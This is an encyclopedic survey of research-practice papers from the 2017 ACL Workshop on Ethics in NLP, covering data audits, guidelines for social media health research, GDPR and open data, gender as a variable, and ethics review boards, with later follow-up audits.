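# Research practice and methodology papers at the Workshop on Ethics in NLP

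## The 2017 workshop and its proposals for handling data about people

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and development of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. The field uses text and speech that people have produced, so a researcher who collects a million Twitter posts to train a system also collects information about the people who wrote them, usually without asking. Medicine has long had rules for studying people, but many NLP researchers come from computer science and engineering, where such rules are less familiar.

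On 4 April 2017 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), held its first Workshop on Ethics in NLP (EthNLP) in Valencia, Spain. The organisers were Dirk Hovy, Shannon Spruit, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender, Michael Strube and Hanna Wallach, who came from universities, a research institute, Google and Microsoft. The proceedings, *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (ACL, 2017), contain thirteen papers. The organisers chose four for talks, eight for posters and one for a demonstration.

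Some of the thirteen papers are about harms caused by language systems. Rachael Tatman, for instance, looked for gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions. Others are about how researchers should work. Brian Larson wrote guidelines on using gender as a variable, Jochen Leidner and Vassilis Plachouras proposed an ethics review process for organisations, and Carla Parra Escartín and colleagues examined shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build systems for the same problem. Three more papers deal with data about people. One audits what researchers do with such data, another offers guidelines for health research on social media, and the third proposes a way to reconcile European data protection law with open data.

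A second workshop followed in New Orleans on 5 June 2018. It drew fewer submissions, and its proceedings, *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (ACL, 2018), contain only two papers, partly because the organisers let authors present work without publishing it.

### The Belmont principles and exempt research

American rules for research on people go back to *The Belmont Report*, a national commission's statement of 18 April 1979 that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online. The commissioners had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose investigators withheld effective treatment from poor black men so as not to interrupt the project.

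The commissioners settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. It requires informed consent, which means that subjects get enough information, understand it and agree freely. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximize the benefits of a study and minimize its risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results, so researchers should not choose subjects merely because they are easy to recruit.

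Shilton's *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research* explains why all three are hard to apply to online data. When a study uses millions of posts, researchers cannot ask everyone who wrote them for consent. Removing names protects individuals, but a study can still bring unwelcome attention to a whole community. People who post online are also a convenience sample, on the whole richer and better educated than the general population.

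In the United States, the principles are applied by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people, one of them from outside the institution. All federally funded research on human subjects needs the board's approval. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) relays an existing definition of a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information.

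Some research on human subjects is exempt from full review. In 2017 the relevant exemption covered existing data if the sources were public, or if the researcher recorded the information in a way that nobody could identify the subjects. The current wording, given in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, keeps both options but adds that researchers who use the second may not contact the subjects or re-identify them.

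An exempt study still needs somebody to decide that it is exempt. Benton and colleagues say that researchers on human subjects must obtain the exemption from the IRB, and that only research without human subjects can go ahead without approval. The regulations are a little looser. They require a correct decision but don't specify who makes it, according to HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*. HHS advises against letting investigators decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. However, an institution may let them complete a checklist, file it and start work the same day. HHS is also considering revising these regulations to widen the exemptions.

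### What researchers reported in 2016

Mieskes (2017), in *A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community*, tried to establish what NLP researchers did with data. She went through 1,758 papers from five 2016 conferences by hand, reading the abstracts and the sections on procedure and data collection. She noted whether the authors had collected data, whether they had published it and what they had done about sensitive content. She had considered automating the work, but authors described their data in too many different ways. She worked alone, so no second reader checked her judgements. Her figures cover only what authors reported, because she did not open the data sets or contact the authors, who would have numbered over 700.

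In 704 of the papers (40 percent), the authors reported collecting data or extending or changing existing data. More than half of these (414) came from LREC, a conference largely about language resources. About 231 of the 704 (32.8 percent) used data from social media or otherwise sensitive data, and only about 8 of those (3.5 percent) reported anonymisation, Mieskes's word for de-identification, which means removing or changing details that would let a reader identify a person in the data.

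Mieskes allows that most of the other 223 teams may have de-identified their data without saying so. Conference papers have page limits, and a sentence about deleted usernames is easy to cut. Her definition of sensitive data also includes everything that users report about themselves online, so some of the 231 papers may have had little to de-identify. In a few cases, though, she could see that the data had not been de-identified, because the papers printed usernames or aliases in their examples. About 7 percent of the data at LREC came from more vulnerable subjects, either in medical settings or in groups such as elderly people, children and people with voice disorders, and she found signs of de-identification in only 10 percent of those cases.

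Her figures on whether other researchers could obtain the data are harder to use, because the text and the table of her paper disagree.

| Availability of data in the 704 papers | Her table | Her text |
|---|---|---|
| Link given | 65.2% | 58% |
| No link | 31.4% | 35% |
| Link does not work | 15.7% | 18% |
| On request | 1.8% | no figure |
| Proprietary | under 1% | under 1% |

The text counts 468 papers with a link, which is 66 percent of 704. That is close to the figure in the table but far from the 58 percent printed beside that count. Mieskes may have divided by the number of data sets, since one paper can use several, but she does not explain the difference. The two figures for dead links may also measure different things. In the text, 18 percent is the share of all links that failed, and 15.7 percent refers to failures on personal pages at research institutions. On any of these readings,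 only about half of the 704 papers offered a working link less than a year after the conferences. Researchers do seem to care about the matter. In a survey Mieskes cites, 84 percent said they considered licensing and distribution when working with language data.

Her remedy was a checklist for authors and reviewers, with five questions:

- Has data been collected?
- How was it collected and processed?
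- Did the authors use or extend existing data, and if so, which?
- Do they give a link or a contact?
- Does the link lead to a private page, a research institute or an official repository?

She also wanted conferences to allow an extra page for these details, and she wanted guidelines to enforce de-identification in papers and talks. The checklist is weaker on privacy than the audit behind it, because it omits two questions she asked about each paper in the audit: whether the data were sensitive and whether the authors had anonymised them. An author could answer the checklist's question "how was it processed?" by describing tokenisation, the splitting of text into words.

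### One post and eight guidelines

Benton and colleagues describe careful treatment in much more detail. They focus on health research, using mental illness as their main example, because both careless research and a lack of research can do serious harm. A careless study can expose someone to stigma or discourage people from seeking treatment. Not carrying out a study may also lead to deaths, in a country where more than 40,000 people die by suicide each year. They give eight guidelines, which are easier to understand through an invented example. Suppose that Anna, who uses Twitter under her own name, writes: "Six months since my schizophrenia diagnosis. First day back at the bakery." A university team wants to use her post, and thousands like it, to train a system that recognises signs of the illness in language.

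A research team should begin with its review board, because Benton and colleagues hold that observing people's activity online is human subjects research and needs at least an exemption. The paper's anonymous reviewers disagreed about this. One thought that online data might not qualify for an exemption if they included account handles. Another thought that health research using only public posts did not involve human subjects, in which case the team would not need to go to the board.

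The disagreement is over whether Anna's post is "identifiable private information". The post identifies her, but it may not be private. If a public post cannot be private, the second reviewer is right. But the current exemption refers to private information that is publicly available, so its drafters evidently thought information could be both. On that view, Anna is a human subject and her post is exempt, even with her name on it, because a public source is enough. The stricter reviewer has a better case if the team's system infers a diagnosis for users who never mention one, because their posts are public but the inference is not. Benton and colleagues call the boundary nebulous and advise researchers in doubt to ask their IRB.

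The team would probably need Anna's consent to read her private messages. Benton and colleagues accept that nobody can obtain consent from millions of people for their public posts, and they suggest a "statement of responsibility" instead. The team would publish on its website what it collects, how it protects the data and what analyses it plans, and users could opt out by sending in their account handle. Anna could opt out only if she came across the page. That is a lot to expect, because many Twitter users in the focus groups they cite did not understand how long posts last, how widely they spread or what software can extract from them. Projects that recruit volunteers avoid this problem, such as OurDataHelps, which asks people to donate their data to mental health research.

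Shilton reports on a survey of 263 people who study online data. Of these, 91.5 percent agreed that researchers should remove a person from a data set on request, and 66 percent thought that researchers should tell people why they are collecting the data. Respondents disagreed about whether informed consent is possible in large studies. The survey team had emailed about 2,800 authors and advertised on mailing lists, so those who answered may care more about ethics than their colleagues do.

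So far the team has only read what Anna wrote. If it sends her a helpline number, or changes what she sees to observe her reaction, it is intervening, and the exemption for public data may no longer apply. Benton and colleagues point to the 2014 Facebook study, in which researchers altered the emotional content of users' news feeds without consent agreements. That study drew an "Editorial Expression of Concern". Benton and colleagues only observed people in their own studies. Help offered in a crisis can do a great deal of good or harm, and a computer scientist may not know how to give it.

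The team should plan storage before it creates any sensitive data. It keeps Anna's post and the label "schizophrenia" in separate files linked by a random number, so that someone who obtains one file does not learn who has which illness. It also restricts access and encrypts the drives. For very sensitive material, Benton and colleagues suggest using a computer with no connection to outside networks. No such system predicts perfectly, so some labels will be wrong, but even those need this protection.

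When the team presents its results, it should leave out Anna's name and picture. That may not be enough, since anyone could find her post by pasting her sentence into a search engine. The team can paraphrase the sentence, or make up a similar post and tell the audience it is artificial. Benton and colleagues do not ask for this every time, and would take fewer precautions with a post by a smoker than with one by a person with schizophrenia.

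De-identification also belongs in the analysis, because the team seldom needs to know who Anna is. The team can remove usernames, web addresses and most metadata, as the organisers of a 2015 competition on depression and post-traumatic stress did with their tweets, but the name of the bakery would remain. In an earlier study of breast cancer message boards, Benton and another group trained a model to find and remove names of people and places, phone numbers and addresses. Even so, Benton and colleagues think perfect anonymisation of text may be impossible because one message can be enough for a search engine to find its author, which is also why quoting a message in a talk is risky.

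If another laboratory asks for the data, Benton and colleagues recommend that the team share them under certain conditions. The other laboratory should accept the same protections and may need approval from its own institutional review board. The managers of MIMIC-III, a database of hospital admissions, also ask for a certificate of training in human subjects research. The team should share only what the other laboratory needs and follow Twitter's terms, which in 2017 limited each downloader to 50,000 tweets a day.

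The last guideline concerns linking data across sites. Anna might, for example, have kept her diagnosis off Twitter and discussed it only on a health forum, under another name. Although both accounts are public, a researcher who matched them by their similar handles would reveal the diagnosis to Twitter followers she had chosen not to tell. De-identified data carry the same risk. Two computer scientists used the public Internet Movie Database to identify users in a data set that Netflix had anonymised.

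Benton and colleagues describe themselves as practitioners, not ethicists, and offer the guidelines as a starting point for a protocol. They support the guidelines with examples and experience, but did not test whether any of the measures makes exposure less likely for someone like Anna, or by how much.

### Publishing data and protecting people

Mieskes wants links to data to work, while Benton and colleagues want researchers to think carefully before sharing data. Each paper allows for the other concern, but the two aims conflict when the data is text, because the words another laboratory needs to repeat an experiment can also identify the people in the data.

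There are several compromises, all with drawbacks. The team could replace every word in Anna's post with a code. Another laboratory could then count how often each code occurs, but could not use lists of names or word vectors (numerical representations of meaning that a model has learned from other text). The team could instead share only the numerical features that its own system computed, but then other laboratories could not prepare the text differently. A third method is to release only the identification number of each tweet, which is common for hate speech data according to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of papers in that area. If Anna deletes her post, later users can no longer retrieve it, which respects her decision but may leave no two laboratories with the same data. Mieskes hoped that in the long run outside researchers would work on sensitive data inside a virtual environment,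 without receiving a copy.

*Integrating the Management of Personal Data Protection and Open Science* (Lewis, Moorkens and Fatema, 2017) examines the same conflict, between protecting personal data and sharing it, under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted by the EU in 2016 and due to apply from May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. It still applies when a researcher has replaced names with codes, if somebody holds the key. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is greater. Meanwhile, the European Commission and other funders were pressing researchers to publish their data. The regulation relaxes some duties for scientific research if researchers use safeguards such as de-identification. But language data is difficult to de-identify because a recording contains a voice, and the timing of a translator's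 keystrokes can reveal who was typing. The regulation also leaves the exact safeguards to each member state, so a data set that is lawful to share in one country might be unlawful to share in another.

Lewis and colleagues' proposal had a legal part and a technical part. The legal part was a contract under which a laboratory receiving personal data would learn what the subjects had agreed to, and would promise to use the data only for those purposes and not to try to identify anyone. Lewis and colleagues wanted the European Commission and the European Language Resources Association to draft standard terms, so that researchers would not have to negotiate each exchange separately.

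For the technical half, Lewis and colleagues turned to the open data movement, which already had machine-readable vocabularies for describing who made a data set, what rights users have and which steps produced it. They proposed adding consent to these records, attached to particular pieces of data. The records would track changes in consent, since a person may narrow or withdraw it after giving it. After a withdrawal, researchers would keep the data only as long as they needed them to verify results, and then destroy them. Later users could check with software whether a planned use was allowed. Lewis and colleagues observed that researchers at the time often promised a committee that they would store or destroy data in a certain way, and hardly anyone checked whether they did. Eventually, a simple badge like those of Creative Commons licences might show which ethical standards a team had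 followed in collecting its data.

This was only a design, and Lewis and colleagues said that annotating the records with consent still needed research. It suits data from experiments better than posts taken from Twitter. A translator who takes part in an experiment signs a form, and software can track what the form allows. There is no consent to record for a Twitter post, only the opt-out that Benton and colleagues proposed.

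### Later audits

Later surveys of NLP papers show more attention to these matters, but large gaps remain. Among the hate speech papers reviewed in *Web(er) of Hate*, 14 stated that an ethics committee had approved or exempted the work. Another 27 discussed ethical matters without saying whether anyone had reviewed the project. De-identification was the most common concern, appearing in 21 papers. That is more than the 8 or so that Mieskes found across five whole conferences, although hate speech researchers have unusual reason to think about it. *Web(er) of Hate* reports a rising trend and repeats Mieskes's caution that a team did not necessarily act unethically just because its paper doesn't mention ethics.

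Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, studied a different group, the annotators whom researchers recruit to label data or judge a system's output. After checking a language model against human readers, they used it to extract details about annotators from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. Reporting improved over that period. Authors usually said how annotators were recruited and how much material they labelled, but often left out their pay and social background.

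Authors at ACL conferences now also fill in a checklist of 23 questions, including some on de-identification, consent and ethics approval. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the forms for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, one of the conferences in Mieskes's audit. Authors who answered "no" to a question had to give a reason, and Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9 percent of these reasons to be poor or in bad faith because they were very short or missing. They found contradictory answers on 6 percent of the forms, and 53 percent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. These percentages measure how carefully authors filled in the form, so they are not directly comparable with the 3.5 percent of 2016. Readers of the 2025 forms have an answer to every question, so they don't have to interpret silence as Mieskes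 did, but they do have to guess how much thought went into each answer.

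## Using gender as a variable in language research

A dataset without people's names may still label their gender. Researchers use such labels to compare how men and women write, or to train systems that guess an author's gender from a text. The author may have supplied the label on a profile page, or somebody may have guessed it from the author's name, and readers often can't tell which. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, complained that NLP researchers published findings about gender without explaining their category ascription, meaning how they had assigned people or texts to a category. He counted seven papers from 2016 that had "gender" in the title and used people's gender as a central variable. Many others used it without mentioning it in the title.

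### Undefined terms and three views of gender

Larson has an ethical objection and a scientific one. The ethical objection comes from the Belmont principle of respect for persons. A researcher who assigns genders to authors based on his own expectations ignores what those authors think about their own gender.

Readers can't test a finding if its central term is undefined. Suppose a paper reports that women use more emoticons. "Women" might mean users who picked "female" from a menu, or users with names like Emily. If a second team gets a different result, it can't know whether the first finding was wrong or the two teams compared different groups. Larson considers the missing definition an ethical fault as well as a scientific one, because he thinks researchers have a duty to do good science even when they have no human subjects. His argument therefore applies even if public posts fall outside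 the rules for human subjects research, as one of Benton and colleagues' reviewers thought.

Larson describes three theories of gender without saying which is right. He thinks the choice depends on the research question. In the folk view, sex and gender are the same thing, and everyone is obviously either male or female. This view could suit a study of how people's language relates to their own ideas about their gender.

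In the performative view, gender consists of behaviour that society expects from people with a particular kind of body. Speaking and writing are part of that behaviour, and each performance both follows and reinforces the norms. A researcher might use this view to study how transgender communities resist the folk view through language, or how people borrow another gender's habits of speech.

The trait view comes from social psychology. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, associates traits such as self-reliance and athleticism with masculinity, and sympathy and loyalty with femininity. A company selling to independent, athletic people could use such traits whether the customers were men or women. But people have to fill in the questionnaire, so it is of little use for texts already collected from the web. Its stereotypes also remain those of 1974, and Larson cites an analysis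 of many studies in which women's masculinity scores rose steadily over 15 years.

### Larson's four guidelines

Larson first asks researchers to state their theory of gender. They can do this briefly, either by quoting a definition from earlier work, with some evidence that they have read it, or by saying what the variable measures. Even an analyst who uses only customers' own answers needs a theory. In 2015, for example, Facebook began to let users describe their gender in a text box, so anyone who analyses the answers has to decide which ones to group together.

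Larson's second guideline is to leave gender out unless the research question needs it. Researchers can easily add gender to a survey, and may then be tempted to compare the women with the men. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the guideline might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that such a check needs gender as a variable, and that anyone who expects to run one should follow his other guidelines from the start. That works for teams that plan ahead, but a team that left gender out and later suspects its system works badly for women has no labels to check with, and must go back to its participants or guess their gender.

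The third guideline, to explain how each label was assigned, takes up the most space in the paper. Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" because people can generally say what their own gender is and asking them respects their autonomy. He admits that a 76-year-old American and a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany might both write "female" but have quite different ideas of what that involves. He also makes an exception for research on how people treat each other. To find out whether a teacher treats boys and girls differently, a researcher may need to know which pupils the teacher takes to be boys.

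Larson gives separate advice for four sources of labels, and his examples show why each needs it:

- If someone else assigned the labels, researchers should report as much as they can about how, and acknowledge the limitation. Koppel and colleagues (2002) predicted the gender of authors in the British National Corpus using labels supplied with the texts, but did not explain where those labels came from.
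- If users chose a label on a platform, researchers should consider who left the question blank, who gave a false answer and who found no suitable option. Larson lists five studies of blogs, Twitter, Facebook and the Chinese site Weibo that used such labels. None reported how many users had stated a gender or what the options were.
- If researchers used a heuristic (a rule of thumb) or their own reading of the texts, they should publish their instructions and any code, and measure how often two people assigned the same label. Herring and Paolillo (2006) looked for clues such as nicknames in blogs, but gave no examples of their decisions and did not say whether a second person had checked them.
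- If researchers grouped people's answers, they should explain the grouping and consider "denaturalizing" the categories, which means giving them names that readers won't mistake for natural kinds.

Larson had tried the last of these himself. In a 2016 study, he gave participants an open text box and received eight different labels. He grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as Gender F, and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. He admits that he still ended up with the two categories of the folk view, but argues that readers can at least see how he got there and criticise it. The grouping lost little information here, because most of the labels were different ways of writing the same two answers. The one detail it lost was that a participant had specified "Cis", meaning that his gender matched the sex recorded at his birth. The new names did not change the comparison, and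 most readers will take F and M to mean female and male anyway.

The fourth guideline is to respect the people being asked about their gender. A form with two options excludes some of them, and adding "other" may insult them. A long list is impractical and may reveal that the study is about gender, while a text box produces answers that are hard to group. Larson offers no solution, but he asks researchers to think about the difficulty and document their decisions.

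He wanted peer reviewers to enforce all this. Like Mieskes, he knew that conference papers have little room, so he suggested adding a few sentences to the paper or attaching a supplement. Reviewers could then consider the supplement's quality when they voted.

### Sororities, hygiene products and first names

One of Larson's examples is a study by Rao and colleagues (2010), who trained a system to predict the gender of Twitter users from their tweets. To find users to label, they began with sources that included sororities, fraternities, and hygiene products for men and for women. This gave them about 500 users of each gender. They reported that women used more emoticons, ellipses and lengthened words such as "nooo".

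Larson objects that Rao and colleagues used one kind of language to assign gender and then predicted it from another. He compares this to the "house of mirrors" that Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen describe in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (2012; journal version 2014). They used the phrase for a slightly different mistake, in which a researcher assumes that there are two genders, describes how they differ, and so can only find evidence for two genders. They thought the assumption might be adequate for someone who only wanted to predict a label.

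Bamman and colleagues' own criticism of Rao and colleagues is more damaging. People connected to sororities and fraternities have "very specific types of gendered identities". Even if every label was correct, the results might not apply to women with no connection to sororities.

Bamman and colleagues assigned their own gender labels by looking up each user's first name in US Social Security records and choosing the gender of most people with that name. They left out rare names. For 95 percent of the remaining users, at least 85 percent of people with the same name had the same recorded gender. The collection contained 14,464 users and about 9.2 million tweets. A statistical model predicted the labels from the 10,000 most common words with 88 percent accuracy.

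They then used a program to group the users into 20 clusters by word use, without regard to gender. Of the 17 clusters large enough to report, 14 were at least 60 percent male or female, so gender was clearly related to how people wrote. But some clusters reversed the overall pattern. On average, women used fewer dictionary words than men, yet the cluster with the highest share of women (90 percent) used more of them than men did. There were also 1,242 men and 1,052 women in clusters where the other gender predominated, so an average for all women describes many women badly.

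Larson praises the study for explaining both its theory and its labels, and leaves other researchers to judge whether it was fair. The study does not meet his gold standard because nobody asked the users their gender, so the 88 percent figure measures agreement with the gender their names suggest.

### What else differs between men's and women's texts

Correct gender labels can still mislead researchers if the men and women in a collection write different kinds of text. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017) demonstrated this with Dutch novels in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*. According to the ACL programme, their paper and Larson's shared a discussion in Valencia.

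Koolen and van Cranenburgh's first collection contained 401 novels in Dutch, all bestsellers or library favourites, with about as many by women as by men. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion or work, and found significant differences between the men's and women's novels in 48 of 66 categories, mostly in stereotypical ways. Women used more pronouns (12.6 percent of words, against 10.1 for men) and more words about emotions and the home. Men used more numbers and more words about work. These differences remained when the researchers looked only at general fiction and suspense. A researcher who stopped there might easily have concluded that men and women write differently.

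But the novels differed in other ways too. In general fiction, more of the women's books were translations. The suspense novels included "literary thrillers", a Dutch subgenre with its own style, typically written by women. Men also read few of the women's novels, so some authors may have been writing for different audiences.

Koolen and van Cranenburgh therefore put together a second collection of 50 novels nominated for two major literary prizes, all originally written in Dutch. None of the LIWC categories differed significantly between men and women in this collection, though a test on only 50 novels can easily miss a real difference. The size of the differences is more informative. The gap between men's and women's averages for words about work was 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much the novels vary) in the first collection and under 0.1 among the prize nominees, but a few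 differences grew, including those for negations and positive emotions. The averages for words about the body were misleading because some of the men used fewer of these words than the women did, while a similar number of men used more.

A machine learning experiment gave a similar result. Koolen and van Cranenburgh trained a system to predict gender on the first collection and tested it on both, using separate novels for training and testing. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed novels and wrong labels, fell from 82.9 out of 100 on the first collection to 70.6 on the nominees. They describe this as a drop of almost 10 points, but their table shows 12.3. Among the nominees, the system classified 24 of 26 men correctly but labelled 12 of 24 women as men.

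Gender may still make a difference to novels, since the system did better than chance and part of the drop may have come from moving to a new collection. But the experiments show that gender can be confounded with translation and subgenre even in a collection with one type of text and equal numbers of men and women. Herring and Paolillo, whose labels Larson criticised, had found something similar in blogs. Women wrote more diaries and men more collections of links, and within each kind of blog the gender differences in the word classes they studied disappeared.

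### Authors nobody can ask

Self-identification is practical for a survey, but researchers can't ask everyone who wrote a collection of millions of web pages. They can ask a sample and use the answers to measure how often a guess is wrong. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that there is no other way to measure it. They cite a study that compared the output of software for guessing gender and race with the answers of nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent, depending on the tool. These rates apply only to people like those in the sample, so a test on authors who mostly live in the United States is a poor guide to a tool's accuracy for users in India. Even a tool with a low overall error rate is wrong about nearly every nonbinary person if it offers only "male" and "female".

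Researchers can also change the question, as Larson did with the teacher. Dong and Wang (2026) develop this idea in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They use "imputation" to mean guessing gender only to draw conclusions about groups or institutions. They consider every such guess illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, but they think it can still yield a valid measurement. For example, a recruiter who discriminates while reading applications reacts to the gender a name suggests, whether or not it is the applicant's gender. To study this, researchers could ask recruiters what gender they associate with each name and build a tool that predicts their answers. The label would then mean only "perceived as a woman from her application".

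Dong and Wang would allow this method only if it brought a benefit that researchers could not reasonably get another way. They also say it is suitable for measuring discrimination against women but not against transgender and nonbinary people, whom it misrepresents.

Gautam and colleagues also accept research on how people perceive names and on what language models associate with them. But they reject any claim about real people's identities that rests on names alone, even when the aim is fairness. One of their examples is Mohammad's *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020), which used first names to study how many NLP authors were women and how often others cited them. Mohammad conceded that names exclude some people and that surveys would be more inclusive, but thought the benefits of using names also counted. Gautam and colleagues point out that he used names to represent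 authors' identity in the count and other people's perception of them in the citations. His citation results are easier to defend, since someone who cites a stranger's paper may know only the name. For the count of women, the names need to be checked against what the authors themselves say about their gender.

### Definitions and guesses since 2017

For *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias to see how they defined and measured gender. They collected 126 papers in 2020 and took a random sample of 50 from a second search in 2021. They sorted the papers into categories, and a paper could fall into more than one.

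| What the papers did | First group (126) | Second group (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Considered only men and women | 118 (93.6%) | 41 (82%) |
| Did not clearly define gender | 62 (49.2%) | 24 (48%) |
| Gave no usable clue to their view of gender | 7 | 2 |
| Included transgender people in theory and method | 1 | 7 |
| Used first names as evidence of gender | 21 | 8 |

The second group was more inclusive but hardly better at defining its terms. All of these papers were about gender bias, so a definition of gender mattered more in them than in most. About a fifth of the first group and a third of the second acknowledged that gender is not binary, usually in a sentence or two, but used a binary method. One paper gives compatibility with the available data sets as its reason for assuming two genders.

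Devinney and colleagues applied Larson's guidelines to the papers and noticed that the guidelines can conflict when software guesses gender from names or photographs. Larson wanted labels to be explained clearly enough for other researchers to repeat the procedure exactly. Software makes this possible, but it ignores what people say about themselves. Only one paper in the second group used authors' self-identification, while five in the first group used annotators' inferences about authors' gender.

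*Gender Trouble in Language Models*, a 2025 audit, still describes the folk view as rarely questioned. It also reports that over 93 percent of the survey's 176 papers used a binary method, but that figure is for the first group only. The total for both groups is 159 papers, or 90 percent.

Some recent researchers do define the term. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), researchers showed language models texts that resembled children's writing and asked for the writer's age and gender. They define "gender" as the category a model assigns to an imaginary writer, and say they make no claims about biological sex. This is the kind of definition Larson asked for, and it was relatively easy to give because there were no real children whose gender the models could get wrong.

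*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) labels the gender of people who wrote papers for ACL and two related conferences. The researchers used lists of names, two automated tools and manual searches, and put their assessment of accuracy in a supplement. They warn that names indicate gender less reliably in Asia than in Europe and America. Even so, they report that they determined the gender of everyone who wrote the NLP papers, and they do not mention asking any of them.

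## Ethics review before, during and after a project

Mieskes and Larson both gave some of their advice to conference reviewers, who see a paper only after the research is finished. In *Ethical by Design*, Leidner and Plachouras (2017) wanted someone to review a project before it began. They worked in research and development at Thomson Reuters, a news and information company, and wrote for companies as well as research institutes.

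### Six principles and a review board

Their starting point was "privacy by design", a set of seven principles by Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy official. Leidner and Plachouras took some of the seven and widened them from privacy to ethics in general, which gave them six principles:

- Plan ahead to avoid ethical problems instead of reacting to them.
- Make ethical conduct the organisation's default.
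- Build ethics into every stage and level of the work.
- Cover the whole life of a technology, from basic research to delivery.
- Publish the process so that others can criticise and improve it.
- Respect the values of users and experimental subjects, not only the organisation's own.

Few people would object to these, but those who accept them can still disagree about a particular project, as Leidner and Plachouras admit in a footnote. They therefore proposed an ethics review board (ERB), modelled on the university boards that approve experiments on people and animals. They believe that experimenting with data about people amounts to experimenting on those people, because the data affects their lives.

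To show what the board would do, one of their examples describes a company that wants to replace its staffed information desks with a system that answers spoken questions. The system is easy to use for a young man in finance with a London accent, but it barely works for an elderly woman from near Glasgow.

Before the project starts, a product manager writes an outline, which the board considers alongside the usual checks by departments such as finance. The board judges the idea as a whole and works out whom it affects, which here would include the staff at the desks and the people who use them. The board can approve or veto the project, and an early veto wastes less money than a later one.

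If the project goes ahead, the team writes detailed specifications and a project plan, and the board reads those too. Members now look at the research methods and at conflicts between values, such as between saving money and serving people with regional accents. They can send documents back with questions, and they keep a permanent record of anything they consider unethical.

Leidner and Plachouras expect review to be much harder during a project. A committee meeting is a poor place to decide whether code is ethical, so they suggest that board members stay in regular informal contact with developers and scientists. For example, if a developer mentions using crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), a board member could suggest paying them at least the legal minimum wage.

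The board reviews the project again when development ends and at regular intervals once the product is in use. For the information desks, one of these later reviews might be the first time anyone notices how many people from Glasgow give up.

Leidner and Plachouras want every affected group on the ethics review board, so a company whose projects automate jobs should include worker representatives. They also suggest philosophers, human rights experts, lawyers, independent members and younger people who are still idealistic. Members don't need to share a moral theory. Leidner and Plachouras hope that a varied group whose members vote by conscience will decide wisely, though they have no evidence for this.

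They also suggest that the people responsible for ethics in each phase report to the chief information officer through a vice president for governance, so that a project's managers would not be in charge of the people reviewing it. An organisation too small to afford a board could buy reviews from an outside contractor, which they call "ERB as a service".

### A spell checker and a swarm of chatbots

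Leidner and Plachouras tried out their process in a thought experiment with two real cases. The older one is the 1978 version of spell, the UNIX spell checker. It emailed words that were not in its dictionary to the program's author, who wanted to improve the dictionary. Leidner and Plachouras don't know whether all users were aware of this. They asked the author but had received no answer while their paper was under review.

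In the other case, chatbots on Twitter flooded #YaMeCance, a hashtag used by people campaigning against violence and corruption in Mexico. The bots made real conversation there impossible, and activists reportedly also faced threats offline.

Leidner and Plachouras think the board would clearly have rejected the chatbots at the planning stage, because their whole purpose was wrong. They are less confident about the spell checker, because checking spelling is fine and the problem was one function that a programmer might forget to mention, hide or consider too minor to report. They suggest that independent consultants could read the code if somebody suspects a questionable practice, though nobody may have a reason to suspect a hidden function.

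The chatbot case is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that whoever proposes a project is honest about its purpose. *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP* (Schnoebelen, 2017) describes an oil-rich country that invited consulting firms to analyse social media opinion of government projects, such as a new stadium. A review board at one of those firms would have assessed the project on that stated purpose, but it later emerged that the aim was to identify dissidents.

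Leidner and Plachouras would let researchers build manipulative bots to test software that detects them, as long as the bots never left a closed test environment. A board therefore could not simply ban such bots.

### When somebody objects

Employees may discover a problem that the board has missed, or work for an organisation without a board. Leidner and Plachouras list eight things they can do, loosely ordered from the mildest to the most serious:

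1. Documentation: keep a record of the facts, plans and problems.
2. Voicing dissent: say that the project is wrong.
3. Escalation: tell senior management or an ethics board, who may not know.
4. Rejection: refuse to take part.
5. Persuasion: try to get the organisation to stop.
6. Resignation: leave.
7. Disclosure: inform regulators, the police or investigative journalists.
8. Demonstration: campaign in public for a change in society.

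One of the paper's reviewers called it naive to expect people to refuse unethical work. Leidner and Plachouras replied that individual choices can make a difference, and that people in sought-after professions can't use the excuse that they had to feed their families. They also cite a survey in which over 40 percent of respondents said they had refused to work on a project for ethical reasons. Their answer is reasonable for engineers who can easily find another job, but less convincing for crowd workers, whom a company can replace within minutes.

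Leidner and Plachouras also consider the objection that a board would slow innovation. They reply that a board protects the company's reputation and customers, and might steer innovation in a better direction. They do not estimate how long reviews would take.

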